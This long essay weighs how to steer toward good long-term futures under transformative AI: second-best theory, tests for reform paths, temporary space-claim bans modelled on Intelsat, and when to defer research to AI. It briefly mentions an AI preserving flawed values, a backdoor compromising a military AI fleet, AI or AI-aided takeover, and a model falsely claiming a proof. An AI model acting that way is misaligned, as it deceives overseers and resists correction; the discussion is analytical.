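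John Rawls held that reform needs an ideal to aim at. He began *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with a perfectly just society in which everyone follows the rules, because he thought only this could give people a systematic grasp of the injustices they actually face. In one of his examples, city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war agree to enslave them instead. He thought this could be an advance, partly because the cities would presumably go on to exchange prisoners. But if they came to depend on slave labour, the treaty could start a lasting injustice. To tell these cases apart, people have to ask what the treaty will lead to as well as whether it helps the prisoners now.

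Amartya Sen replied in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that an ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two options. We can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. And someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, though the mixture is closer to red.

Sen is right about comparing two societies as they stand. Choosing between paths is harder, as the philosopher A. John Simmons pointed out in defence of Rawls. We can choose between two small peaks by height alone only if the routes onward from them are equally good. A climber who wants to reach Everest might be better off in a valley in Nepal than at the top of Kilimanjaro.

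### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Even reformers who know the ideal can't assume that each step towards it is an improvement. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if a society can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may leave it worse off.

For example, suppose a factory has a monopoly and pollutes a river. The price buyers will pay starts at $100 and falls by $1 with each unit sold. Making each unit costs $20 and does $50 of damage to a town downstream. An ideal economy would have competition instead of a monopoly, and a tax that made producers pay for the damage.

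| Situation | Units sold | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax (today) | 40 | $400 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | −$800 |
| Monopoly with a $50 tax | 15 | about $340 |
| Competition with a $50 tax | 30 | $450 |

The monopolist charges too much and so sells too little, which happens to protect the river. If the government only breaks up the monopoly, output doubles and the pollution does more harm than the goods are worth. If it only taxes the pollution, the monopolist cuts output too far. Making both reforms together helps, even though either one alone does harm.

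Gerald Gaus developed a theory of problems like this in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictured possible societies as a landscape, with similar societies near each other and more just ones higher up. If the landscape is one smooth mountain, people can reach the top by always walking uphill, without knowing what is there. If it is rugged, with many peaks and valleys, walking uphill may leave them stuck on a low peak. The town in the table is on a low peak, because each single reform leads downhill even though the ideal beyond is higher.

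Making one improvement after another can also take people further from the best option. Suppose a town widens its roads a little every year. Journeys get faster each time, but the shops move to the outskirts. A tram through a compact centre would have been better than any road, but eventually it would have no passengers.

This would favour Rawls if people could see the highest peak and so knew which valleys to cross, but Gaus argued that they can't see it well. They know much less about very different societies than about ones similar to their own, so they often face what he called *the Choice*, between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a distant ideal that may not be as good as it looks. Suppose a society on a low peak scores 60, and a distant ideal would score 95 if its supporters are right about it and 20 if they are wrong. Even if nothing is lost on the journey, people should set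 out only if the supporters have more than about a 53% chance of being right. That chance is probably lower than it seems, because if planners compare a hundred distant societies using rough guesses, the one they rank highest is likely to be one they overrated.

Gaus's argument is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the year 3000, but a weaker reason to keep society as it is. Transformative AI would make society unfamiliar whether or not people had chosen a long-term goal. Even a government that kept all its laws the same would soon be applying them to a society unlike any its officials had seen.

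MacAskill compares this situation to being lost in the wilderness, where people who don't know their destination can still go to higher ground and look around. That is sensible as long as the high ground gives a better view and they can get down again. *Mapping Positive Visions* similarly separates visions that describe a destination from those that describe a "generator", meaning conditions or processes that should produce good outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. To judge a generator, people have to look at features of the path itself.

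### Seven tests for a path

Several writers suggest such features. The combined list in the table is a synthesis, as are the tests marked that way.

| Test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| It raises the chance of very good outcomes without raising the chance of terrible ones | Synthesis, adapted from MacAskill's definition of viatopia |
| It looks good on many moral views | MacAskill and *Mapping Positive Visions* |
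| People can reverse it | Popper and MacAskill |
| People can find and correct errors | Popper and MacAskill |
| Power stays spread | MacAskill and Buterin |
| It includes a credible transition from the present | *Mapping Positive Visions* |
| It holds if others do not cooperate | Synthesis |

Each of these can mislead. To tell whether a path makes terrible outcomes more likely, we have to compare its risk with the risk we would face otherwise, not with today's risk. Suppose the risk of dictatorship rises from 5% to 6% under a treaty, but would have risen to 10% without it. The treaty is a success, though it may look like a failure. The numbers will also be guesses, and where people are clueless about long-term effects, they may not know whether a step raises the risk or lowers it.

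Agreement between people with different moral views is reassuring only if they don't share a blind spot, as most ancient Greek philosophers did about slavery. People also agree easily on vague aims, such as a fair division of the galaxies. *Mapping Positive Visions* recommends faster work on tools that help people reason, forecast and negotiate, because almost every vision it surveys needs them. This is probably good advice, but the same tools could help a dictator plan.

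A change may be reversible in law but not in practice. If a parliament gave digital minds the vote, it would later need their votes to take that right away. If it let companies own digital minds, a later parliament could repeal the law, but MacAskill worries that decision-makers will have got used to an arrangement that benefits them. Reversibility is also a drawback when a change is good. The people who ended slavery in the United States wrote the ban into the Constitution so that it would be hard to undo.

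Error correction needs somebody to notice the error and somebody with a reason to fix it. MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. That would silence the minds most likely to notice a mistake. People also often leave known errors alone. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he says that decades of research favour other voting methods over the common one, where each voter picks one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins. Few places have switched, because a new method would shift the balance of power, and the people who would have to adopt it won under the old one.

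He also argues that an AI with a slightly wrong moral view will probably try to preserve it, while one with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might use that method to discover the mistake. Developers therefore have more room for error when they give an AI a method than when they give it a set of values. However, he doubts that companies will take this approach, because they want their models to give predictable and uncontroversial answers. An AI that revises its own morals is also harder to keep under human control.

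Power can look more widely spread than it is. Stefan Torges notes in Forethought's newsletter that if all the drones in an army run on the same AI system, one hidden backdoor could compromise the whole force. Ten countries with equal numbers of drones would have the same problem if they all bought their military AI from the same company.

Most visions fail the test about transition because they skip the dangerous period in which AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished, and nobody yet knows who will hold power. *Mapping Positive Visions* warns that this period could bring a "last scramble" for position. A vision that leaves it out is missing the part that people could act on now. But a detailed transition plan can seem more credible than it is. A plan that needs eight independent steps to work, each with a 90% chance, has only a 43% chance of succeeding.

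Dismissing every plan that looks politically impossible today can also be a mistake. MacAskill mentions that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of wars, and that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late 1970s, within a decade of fighting each other.

A plan that works without cooperation is safer than one that depends on everybody's goodwill. But a government that relies on this test alone can justify almost any arms race on the grounds that someone else would otherwise win. It would also have to reject most treaties, including many that have worked for decades.

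### When the tests conflict

A plan that can survive without everyone's cooperation often needs a strong authority, which conflicts with spreading power. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but he also thinks most of the benefit comes from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and stops the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The monopoly would protect the plan from rivals, but it would also make the project an attractive target for a takeover.

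Spreading power can even lower the chance of a very good outcome. Suppose the future will be very good only if people get five separate decisions right. If five independent groups each make one decision, with a 50% chance of getting it right, all five go right about 3% of the time. A single ruler might have a 40% chance of getting everything right and otherwise get everything wrong. She would be less likely than the groups to get any given decision right, but about thirteen times as likely to produce the very good future. MacAskill recognises that multiplying factors together has this consequence, but gives reasons not to seize power because of it: other people will resist, those who gain power may not use it as nobly as they expected to, and it's hard to know who the responsible people are.

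Those are good reasons, and the example also has a large risk that is easy to miss. In the other 60% of cases, the ruler gets everything wrong and there may be nobody left who can remove her. Someone who wants to avoid terrible outcomes should therefore still prefer the five groups, unless they expect the groups to fail in an equally terrible way.

How people weigh these conflicts will depend on what they fear. *Mapping Positive Visions* observes that those who worry most about terrorists or criminals misusing AI tend to accept more concentrated power, while those who worry most about lock-in want power distributed even if this causes some chaos. Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how easy it will be to defend against engineered viruses, so evidence could reduce it.

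Lipsey and Lancaster's result also applies to these tests, so a path that passes six isn't always better than one that passes four. Easily changed rules, for instance, are valuable while power is spread out but dangerous when it's concentrated. In 2010, a party alliance in Hungary won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution, and the next year it did so with only its own votes. People should therefore use the tests to find weaknesses in a plan, not just count how many it passes.

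### Who gets the resources in space?

Space resources are a useful case for trying out the tests. MacAskill thinks that if nothing changes, the rule could well be "seizers keepers", under which the country or company that takes something first keeps it indefinitely. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 stops countries from claiming territory in space, but it's unclear which private uses it forbids, and the United States is very permissive about private extraction. He expects perhaps a few years between leaders realising that large-scale settlement is coming and the settlement itself.

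The alternative is an explicitly temporary rule. One that combines several of MacAskill's suggestions might impose a twenty-year ban on claiming permanent ownership of anything beyond Earth orbit, and on launching anything towards another star without international approval. Scientific missions and small-scale mining could go ahead. To keep the rule after the twenty years, the parties would have to authorise it again.

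Seizers keepers does badly on reversibility, since few owners would give a galaxy back. It also has a poor record on Earth, even where one government was in charge. The United States opened land in Oklahoma to settlers on a first-come basis in 1889, and some people entered early. New America's *Someday We'll Have to Deal With Squatters in Space* recounts that the land office had recorded roughly 5,000 contested claims by 1892. Officials usually cancelled the premature claims, but many claimants used or sold the land while the cases dragged on, and other people hesitated to sow fields they might lose. Space has no equivalent office to settle claims, and a claimant with an army of robots would be much harder to evict.

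The temporary rule also looks good on many moral views, because waiting would sacrifice so little. At the rate Ord gives for the expansion of space, a twenty-year wait would put about four billionths of the reachable universe out of range. Keeping industry out of the rest of the solar system would be a larger sacrifice, because it would put a much lower ceiling on growth. MacAskill counts this as a benefit, because it would slow a dangerous period. Someone who wants abundance as soon as possible would disagree, though people could become many times richer on Earth before they reached that ceiling.

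How well the rule would keep power spread out depends on how large an advantage the first country in space would have. Military planners often assume such an advantage exists without saying what they mean by "first mover", according to McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Forethought, 30 October 2026), Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse estimate that taking the best orbits and sites on the Moon would add only about 5–7% to a rival's costs. Shooting down rivals' rockets at launch would be far more effective. A system of armed satellites to do this might cost $150–390 billion to set up, though rivals could try to overwhelm it or threaten war on Earth.

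Overall, they give an 85% chance that the first mover gets a big lead that others could still recover from, a 10% chance that space mostly reflects existing power on Earth, and a 5% chance that the lead becomes decisive. These numbers are judgements, but a 5% chance of one country dominating everyone else is a strong reason to want some rule. The rule can't remove the whole danger. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suspected that a country growing explosively could gain a decisive lead without leaving Earth.

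### What Intelsat shows about temporary rules

The best precedent for starting with a temporary agreement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that the interim agreements gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, although important decisions needed a larger majority. Other countries accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate, which let the work begin quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time for people to watch the moon landing.

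Talks on the permanent terms began the same year, and the new terms took effect in 1973. The final *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* continued the existing satellite system "on a definitive basis" and limited any one member to 40% of the votes. So the leading country kept its promise, even though it lost its majority by doing so.

It had a good reason to, because a telephone call from New York to Nairobi needs a ground station at both ends, so the United States couldn't run a global network without other countries. A company that mines asteroids with robots wouldn't need other countries in this way. The imbalance in space could also be greater. Forethought's podcast discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Other countries would need a different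 kind of leverage, which some have for now. The US depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan for essential parts of the chip supply chain, which MacAskill expects to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They would do better to ask for a rule on space at that stage than after the mining robots have launched.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is a less encouraging precedent. Its members promised to set up an international system for lunar resources once mining was about to become feasible, but fewer than twenty countries joined, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The agreement would have limited the leading powers later and offered them little at the time, whereas Intelsat gave the United States a working network almost at once. A space rule would probably need to offer a similar early benefit, such as clear legal permission for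 the small mining projects that companies want to start soon.

MacAskill suggests that countries could also agree now to a rule that takes effect only when a threshold is reached, for instance when the space economy grows to 1% of the size of the Earth's. This makes the transition more credible, because governments give up nothing today. But Stone and his colleagues cite an estimate that the space industry is already about 0.6% of the world economy, driven by services such as communications and navigation. A few more satellite networks could trigger the rule before anyone had mined an asteroid. The amount of material extracted beyond Earth orbit would be a better trigger.

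### Would countries keep the rule?

Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year by obeying the rule. If one of them cheats, it gains 5 that year, the rule collapses, and both get 1 point a year from then on. As long as each year has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another, neither gains overall by cheating. MacAskill thinks several agreements to slow an intelligence explosion could work this way, because countries would quickly find out what their rivals were doing. Rockets are also much harder to hide than software.

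But the threat of future losses deters a country only if it expects its rivals to be able to impose them. If a year of cheating gave it permanent control of the solar system, it could ignore what its rivals did afterwards. Stone and colleagues estimate that rivals could probably recover from another country's early lead, which is mildly reassuring.

The parties might also want to use force to uphold the rule. But armed satellites that could stop an illegal launch could also stop every rival's launch, so whoever enforced the rule could lock everyone else out of space. The parties could reduce this danger by requiring several countries to approve each use of the satellites, or by relying on inspections and trade sanctions, which are weaker but don't give anyone a weapon for taking over.

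The end of the ban's twenty years is another weak point. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Madison replied that as the date approached, people who wanted to keep the existing property rights would fight violently with those who wanted new ones. In space, everyone would know when the ban might lapse and could spend the years before lining up rockets, like settlers on the Oklahoma border.

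MacAskill mentions that a ban could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, since AI might do centuries of thinking in a few years. That would tie the deadline to how much people could have learned, but a country that wanted the ban to end sooner could run pointless calculations to bring the deadline forward.

The parties therefore need to agree at the start on what happens if the talks fail. If the ban ends, the country with the most rockets has a reason to let the talks fail. If it continues until everyone agrees on something better, a single country can keep it in place forever. A compromise would be to open a small, equal share of the solar system to each country and keep the rest closed for another twenty years. The leading country would then gain little by walking out, and countries that wanted to expand would get somewhere to start.

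## Should this research be done now or left to more capable AI?

A temporary ban on claiming space would give people time to think, and by then AI systems might do much of the thinking for them. If those systems will soon be better than any human at philosophy and strategy, it isn't obvious why people should work on these questions today. Even when a choice is important and lasting, it can be best to leave the research on it until later.

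### What to do early and what to do late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when different kinds of work are worth most. The main reason to wait is what he calls *nearsightedness*: the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years on one part of a problem, then learn that another part mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have solved the first part anyway. For example, the British government published a detailed plan for an influenza pandemic in 2011, but the 2020 pandemic was caused by a coronavirus, and the plan was poorly suited to it.

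Some work is worth more when it comes early. One example is choosing a direction, which Ord calls *course setting*, because a group heading the wrong way loses less if it finds out sooner. People who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruits can bring in more recruits, so Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. And some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders need to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

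He thought specific research in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. But he relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 240 times larger in thirty years, but only 1.44 times larger in two, so anyone who expects transformative AI around 2028 has much less reason to spend time on recruitment. They also have less reason to fear nearsightedness, because the decisions are closer. Short timelines weaken the case for course setting least. Asking whether power should stay spread out is mostly course setting, while drafting a property code for other galaxies is specific work that later discoveries could easily make useless.

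Ord later added a reason for early specific work, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives soon, when researchers have done only 100 years of work in total, and a 90% chance that it arrives much later, when they have done 10,000. If the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the amount already done, that year is worth a hundred times as much in the early case. The early case, though unlikely, then accounts for over 90% of the expected value of working now. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will arrive, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how people divide the work than for what each person does.

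### Decisions that come before good advice

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers an argument for working only on alignment now and leaving other problems until later. The argument is that superintelligence will either be badly misaligned, in which case it will take over and nothing else will matter, or aligned, in which case people can ask it to solve their other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery far faster, for example, searching for drugs with today's methods helps only the patients who fall ill before then.

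The argument for waiting leaves out what could happen before superintelligence arrives. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. The group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before that of AI systems taking over by themselves, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have power. AI may also damage public debate before anyone can use it to repair the damage.

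Even advice that arrives in time can be hard to trust. If companies train AI systems not to ask for rights, as MacAskill expects, then asking one whether digital minds deserve rights would be like asking a company's lawyer whether the company owes you money. The answer might be right, but people would need an independent way to judge it. Human philosophers have biases too, but they are less likely to share the same ones because they don't all work for the same few employers.

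Other opportunities close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many countries build drone armies later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. People also take time to change their minds, however fast AI can think. In the 1960s, American scientists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would fuel the arms race. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin dismissed the idea in 1967, and his government did not sign a treaty limiting such defences until 1972. Elections add delays too, since whoever wins the US presidency in November 2028 will normally hold it until January 2033, which could cover the whole intelligence explosion.

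Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, and could agree now that the winner will share. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have that reason to sign. The agreement helps only if it still binds the winner, which is hard to ensure.

These are good reasons to act early, but several are weak reasons to *research* good futures early. People don't need a theory of the best future to know that a coup would be bad, and to prevent one they mostly need laws, security and votes. The research matters more where people have to act early and don't know which action is better. Rules for digital minds are an example, because either granting them votes or letting companies own them could be a disaster.

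### Having a proposal ready

In 1982, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas lying around. John Maynard Keynes and the American official Harry Dexter White began drafting plans for the postwar monetary system in 1941. Those drafts allowed delegates from 44 countries to reach agreement in three weeks at Bretton Woods in July 1944. An intelligence explosion would probably leave governments even less time, making them more likely to adopt proposals their officials already know.

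A proposal prepared in advance isn't necessarily good. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because officials had wanted some of its surveillance powers for years. And even when an AI system can write a hundred constitutions in an afternoon, few officials will have read a proposal, argued about it and come to trust the people behind it. The argument therefore supports building a group of people who understand a few proposals well more than it supports writing many proposals.

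A few people could now have a large influence on some of these debates. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* estimates that the space industry spends tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, which a single rich donor could match. Forethought's research fellowship on space governance has three full-time scholars for six months, plus some time from one or two other people. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that someone could add a clause to a new space law that makes any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement, and he thinks there might be little resistance.

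Hardly anyone in government takes the subject seriously. MacAskill says the relevant parties seem to regard very rapid expansion into space within 10–30 years as almost impossible. Inserting a clause would therefore meet little resistance, but it is also hard to get anyone to discuss a whole system of property rights.

Fields also take years to build. A student who starts a doctorate on the rights of digital minds this autumn will probably finish around 2031. That is too late for the first decisions if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2050, she could spend nearly twenty years on the subject and train others. So the need to build a field is a strong reason to start now only if transformative AI takes a fairly long time to arrive.

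### The case for deferring

Those who favour deferring point out that there are far more open questions than people to work on them. If a question can safely wait until AI makes much more research possible, working on it today adds very little to what AI will soon produce, and it takes researchers away from questions that can't wait. They therefore want people to ask what decision an answer would affect, and when somebody has to make it. By default, they would leave questions about superintelligence, digital minds or distant galaxies for later, unless somebody can show why part of the answer is needed soon.

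Their other reason is that the early part of the transition is easier to foresee. It is safer to ask what position humanity should be in a few years from now and which steps would be hard to reverse. Reasoning backwards from the best use of a galaxy to what parliaments should do in 2027 requires getting every stage in between roughly right. The nearer questions still require some thought about the future, but much less than a theory of utopia does.

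MacAskill applies the same reasoning to his own work. He told 80,000 Hours that his new theory of population ethics is probably his best intellectual contribution, but that much of this work could wait until AI is better at it.

AI will probably keep improving every year, though, so a society that always waited for better advice would never decide anything. Deferring makes sense only with a deadline, which people have to work out in advance.

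### How much is present work worth if AI does more later?

Ord put this argument into a simple model on the Effective Altruism Forum. He assumes that research has *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of the total work on a question brings the same benefit. The value of an extra hour is then inversely proportional to the total hours worked. If people do 1,000 hours of work on a question and AI raises the total to 100,000, an extra hour becomes worth a hundredth as much.

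Let *p* be the probability that AI raises the total a hundredfold before anyone needs the answer, and suppose that otherwise it adds nothing. Compared with a world where AI never helps, an hour of work today is worth

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 1/100 = 1 − 0.99*p*.

| Chance that AI does a hundred times as much work in time | Value of an hour's work now, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
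| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 2% |

If the chance of later help from AI is 50%, the value of present work falls by half. Ord points out that the best project on one topic is often more than twice as good as the best project on another, so halving the value often won't change what a person should do. At 90%, the value falls roughly tenfold, which will change many people's plans. He concludes that the chance of later help should be one factor in choosing what to study, but shouldn't rule out any topic.

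The model can also be used to decide how many people should work on each question. A group gets the most from its time when an extra hour is equally valuable on every question. If *x* people work on a question and *p* is the chance that AI will help with it in time, the value of one more person is roughly (1 − *p*)/*x*, so the number of people should be proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose 100 researchers have two equally important questions, one that AI certainly won't help with in time and one where it has a 90% chance of doing so. About 91 should work on the first and 9 on the second. If the second question is ten times as important, they should split evenly.

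Most of the disagreement is about how high *p* can go. Ord thinks it is hard to be more than 90% sure for many questions. The best systems might be inside a company that doesn't let outsiders use them. People might need the analysis earlier than expected, because others have to hear an idea and get used to it before they act on it. AI might also become superb at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy. But some questions can safely be left for later, as air traffic control could have been in 1850. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% cuts the value of present work more than fivefold, and few people can judge their own confidence that finely.

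Ord admits that his model allows only for overwhelming help from AI or none. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of no help, a 40% chance that AI doubles the total amount of work, and a 50% chance that it multiplies it by a hundred. An hour of work now is then worth 0.1 + 0.4/2 + 0.5/100, or about 31% of what it would be worth without AI. That is almost three times the figure for a 90% chance of overwhelming help. AI has a 90% chance of helping in both cases, but modest help leaves plenty for humans to do.

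A harder problem is that present work on a late question pays off almost entirely in worlds where AI help doesn't come, and those worlds may be unusual. For example, one company may be racing ahead in secret, led by people who don't read policy papers. If they are half as likely to use the research as people in an ordinary world, its value halves again. Or they may rely on it more, because they have nothing else. Ord agrees that, strictly speaking, researchers should think about those worlds in particular, though he is unsure how much this would change. Thinking about them does suggest writing for a reader who has little time and no AI adviser.

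### How good is AI at philosophy and strategy?

In 2026, whether to do this research now or leave it to more capable AI depended heavily on the kind of philosophy. MacAskill had the main idea for his theory of population ethics about two years before his interview with 80,000 Hours, but he lacked the mathematics to make it work. On this theory, copies of a life, or lives very similar to it, add less and less value, so a varied future is better than endless repetition of the best life. He could state a crude version with a list of separate types of life, but not a smooth one. He got the missing mathematics from GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model. He spent about $1,000 on it in one month, and it once ran for 70 minutes on a single question. He believes philosophers who work on formal problems could become two to four times more productive.

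It also made mistakes that a careless reader would miss. It could define a term one way on page three and another way on page eight. It told MacAskill's co-author, Christian Tarsney, that it had proved a conjecture of his when it hadn't. Some of its other proofs assumed something very close to the conclusion. When MacAskill asked for as many objections to a view as possible, he got about twenty, most of them worthless and one very good. If it takes him five minutes to dismiss each bad one, he can find the good one in less than two hours, which is well worth an expert's time, but someone who can't tell which objection is good gains much less.

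The model performed worse in *macrostrategy*, research on the large-scale developments and choices that matter most for the long-run future. It was good at collecting facts from unfamiliar sciences and producing examples, but MacAskill says its answers to difficult questions without an established literature read like the work of a management consultant or a high school essay.

This is one philosopher's experience, and newer models have since replaced the one he used. But there are reasons to expect the pattern to last for some time. Developers can automatically check a proof or a computer program and reward the model when its work is correct. Ord notes that the latest training methods work mainly for skills that developers can check this way and care enough to train. In its list of projects, Forethought adds that few people are competent to grade strategic reasoning, and that the text models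 learn from contains few great examples of it. The finding that AI agents are still weak at coming up with research ideas, even in AI research, also suggests that the pattern will last.

A productivity gain of two to four times is also far below the hundredfold increase in Ord's model, and would leave an hour of human work worth at least a quarter of what it was. AI helps most with formal questions, such as how to add up the value of different lives, which are among the easiest to postpone. It has helped least with loosely defined questions about power, institutions and timing, which people will probably have to answer first.

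### Buying the research from AI

One response is to prepare now to buy macrostrategy from AI as soon as it's good enough. Forethought thinks this preparation could bring useful AI macrostrategy forward by three to six months. If AI could produce a hundred times as much research as people do now, three months of it would equal 25 years of work at the present rate. The head start would matter most if a major decision fell within those months.

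The plan is to write tests that separate good strategic reasoning from flattery and from a reluctance to reach taboo conclusions, and to collect examples and ratings from people such as graduate students in philosophy. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have already assembled a set of conceptual arguments with ratings from thoughtful people, but Forethought estimates that useful training would take dozens of times more. The organisers would also sign contracts for computing power and early access to new models, and be ready to spend well over $100 million running them.

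Donors might be able to fund more research by waiting. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times, and that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. A donor with $1 million could pay five researchers $200,000 each for a year now. If her investment grew tenfold, she could buy $10 million of AI research later. MacAskill and Davidson describe their work as early-stage, and waiting is risky because the returns depend on the market having underestimated AI, and other buyers will want the same chips at the same time. Researchers can't save their time the way donors save money, so even a donor who waits has no reason to want philosophers to put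 off their work.

Leaving the research to later AI also requires a lot of human work first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends writing well-defined questions in advance and collecting the data that specialised systems will need. Procurement and privacy rules may prevent officials from using the best AI, and changing those rules takes time. Officials may also ignore correct advice that they dislike. A government that plans to leave its hardest questions to AI without this preparation may get the answers too late or ignore them.

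The choice of graders poses a subtler danger. If most of the ratings come from people who share MacAskill's interests and assumptions, an AI trained on those ratings will tend to favor the same assumptions, and can repeat them in very many outputs. The graders should therefore include people who think the whole approach is mistaken.

### Which questions belong now?

A rough rule that follows from Ord's model is to prioritise questions by their importance multiplied by the chance that adequate AI help won't come before somebody has to decide. The table applies this rule to six questions by judgement.

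| Question | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who should control a project to build superintelligence, and what should stop its leaders from seizing power? | Now | The decision comes before superintelligence can advise on it, and whoever wins may keep control of the advice |
| What temporary protections should digital minds have? | Now | Companies are already shaping what AI systems say about themselves, and early habits may last |
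| Should new space agreements restrict claims beyond the solar system? | Now | Governments may settle the wording by about 2027, and a short clause needs little research |
| How can people tell good AI advice on ethics and strategy from bad? | Now | Anyone who wants to defer the other questions needs an answer first |
| Which theory of population ethics is correct? | Mostly later | AI already helps a lot with formal work, and few early decisions depend on the details |
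| How should people divide the galaxies? | Later | A temporary ban would leave time for AI to help |

Some of these choices about what to study now and what to leave until later depend on each other. Leaving the division of galaxies until later is reasonable only if people agree on the ban in time. Temporary protections for digital minds can come first only if they really are temporary, so the question of who may delete a mind with a thousand copies needs an answer now, before the question of how many votes it should have.

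The late questions should still get some attention. Suppose the question of how to divide the galaxies is ten times as important as the wording of the next space agreement, and there is a 95% chance that AI will answer it in time. If the agreement can't wait, Ord's rule says the galaxies should get half as many researchers as the agreement. Of the three full-time scholars in Forethought's fellowship, one would work on the galaxies and two on the agreement.

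## How does this work compare with preventing catastrophe?

Even urgent research on the long-term future competes for people and money with work on keeping humanity alive. For example, a lawyer who spends two years on rules for distant galaxies could have spent them on rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell compare the two kinds of work in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). In their model, *S* is the chance that humanity survives this century, and *F* is the average value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. The model assumes that nobody today can affect the chance of surviving later centuries.

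Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view. The expected value of the future is then 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Forethought points out that, on these figures, raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

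| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from perfect quality ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell settle on a ratio of about 100, but it depends heavily on where they draw the line between a failure to survive and a disappointing future. They count a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within a thousandth of zero. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a future worth 0, a 50% chance of one worth 0.01, perhaps under a permanent dictator, and a 30% chance of one worth 0.25. *S* is again 80% and *F* is 10%, so the ratio is 36. Bostrom would presumably call the dictatorship an existential catastrophe too. Preventing catastrophe could then add 0.17, while perfecting the remaining 30% of futures would add about 0.23. This broader definition of catastrophe lowers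 the ratio to 1.3, even though the probabilities and values are the same.

Worlds that need saving may also be worse than average. In one of MacAskill and Trammell's examples, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world was badly run, so the future they saved is worth about 0.019 on average, roughly a fifth of the 0.1 expected beforehand. Worlds at higher risk could also have better futures. If AI software could become far more efficient than it is now, a takeover would be more likely, but the same computers could also support more value afterwards.

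### What would one more person add?

These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. Someone choosing a career needs to know how much one more person would help, which depends on how hard each problem is and how many people already work on it.

Suppose 1,000 people work on survival and 50 on quality. Suppose also that each doubling of the workforce solves a tenth of the survival problem but only a hundredth of the quality problem. One more person would then solve about twice as large a share of the quality problem, because she adds proportionally more to a group of 50 than to a group of 1,000. If the quality problem is 36 times as big as the survival problem, she would do about 70 times as much good working on quality. But if governments ignore the quality research, so that a doubling solves only a ten-thousandth of the quality problem, she would do more good working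 on survival.

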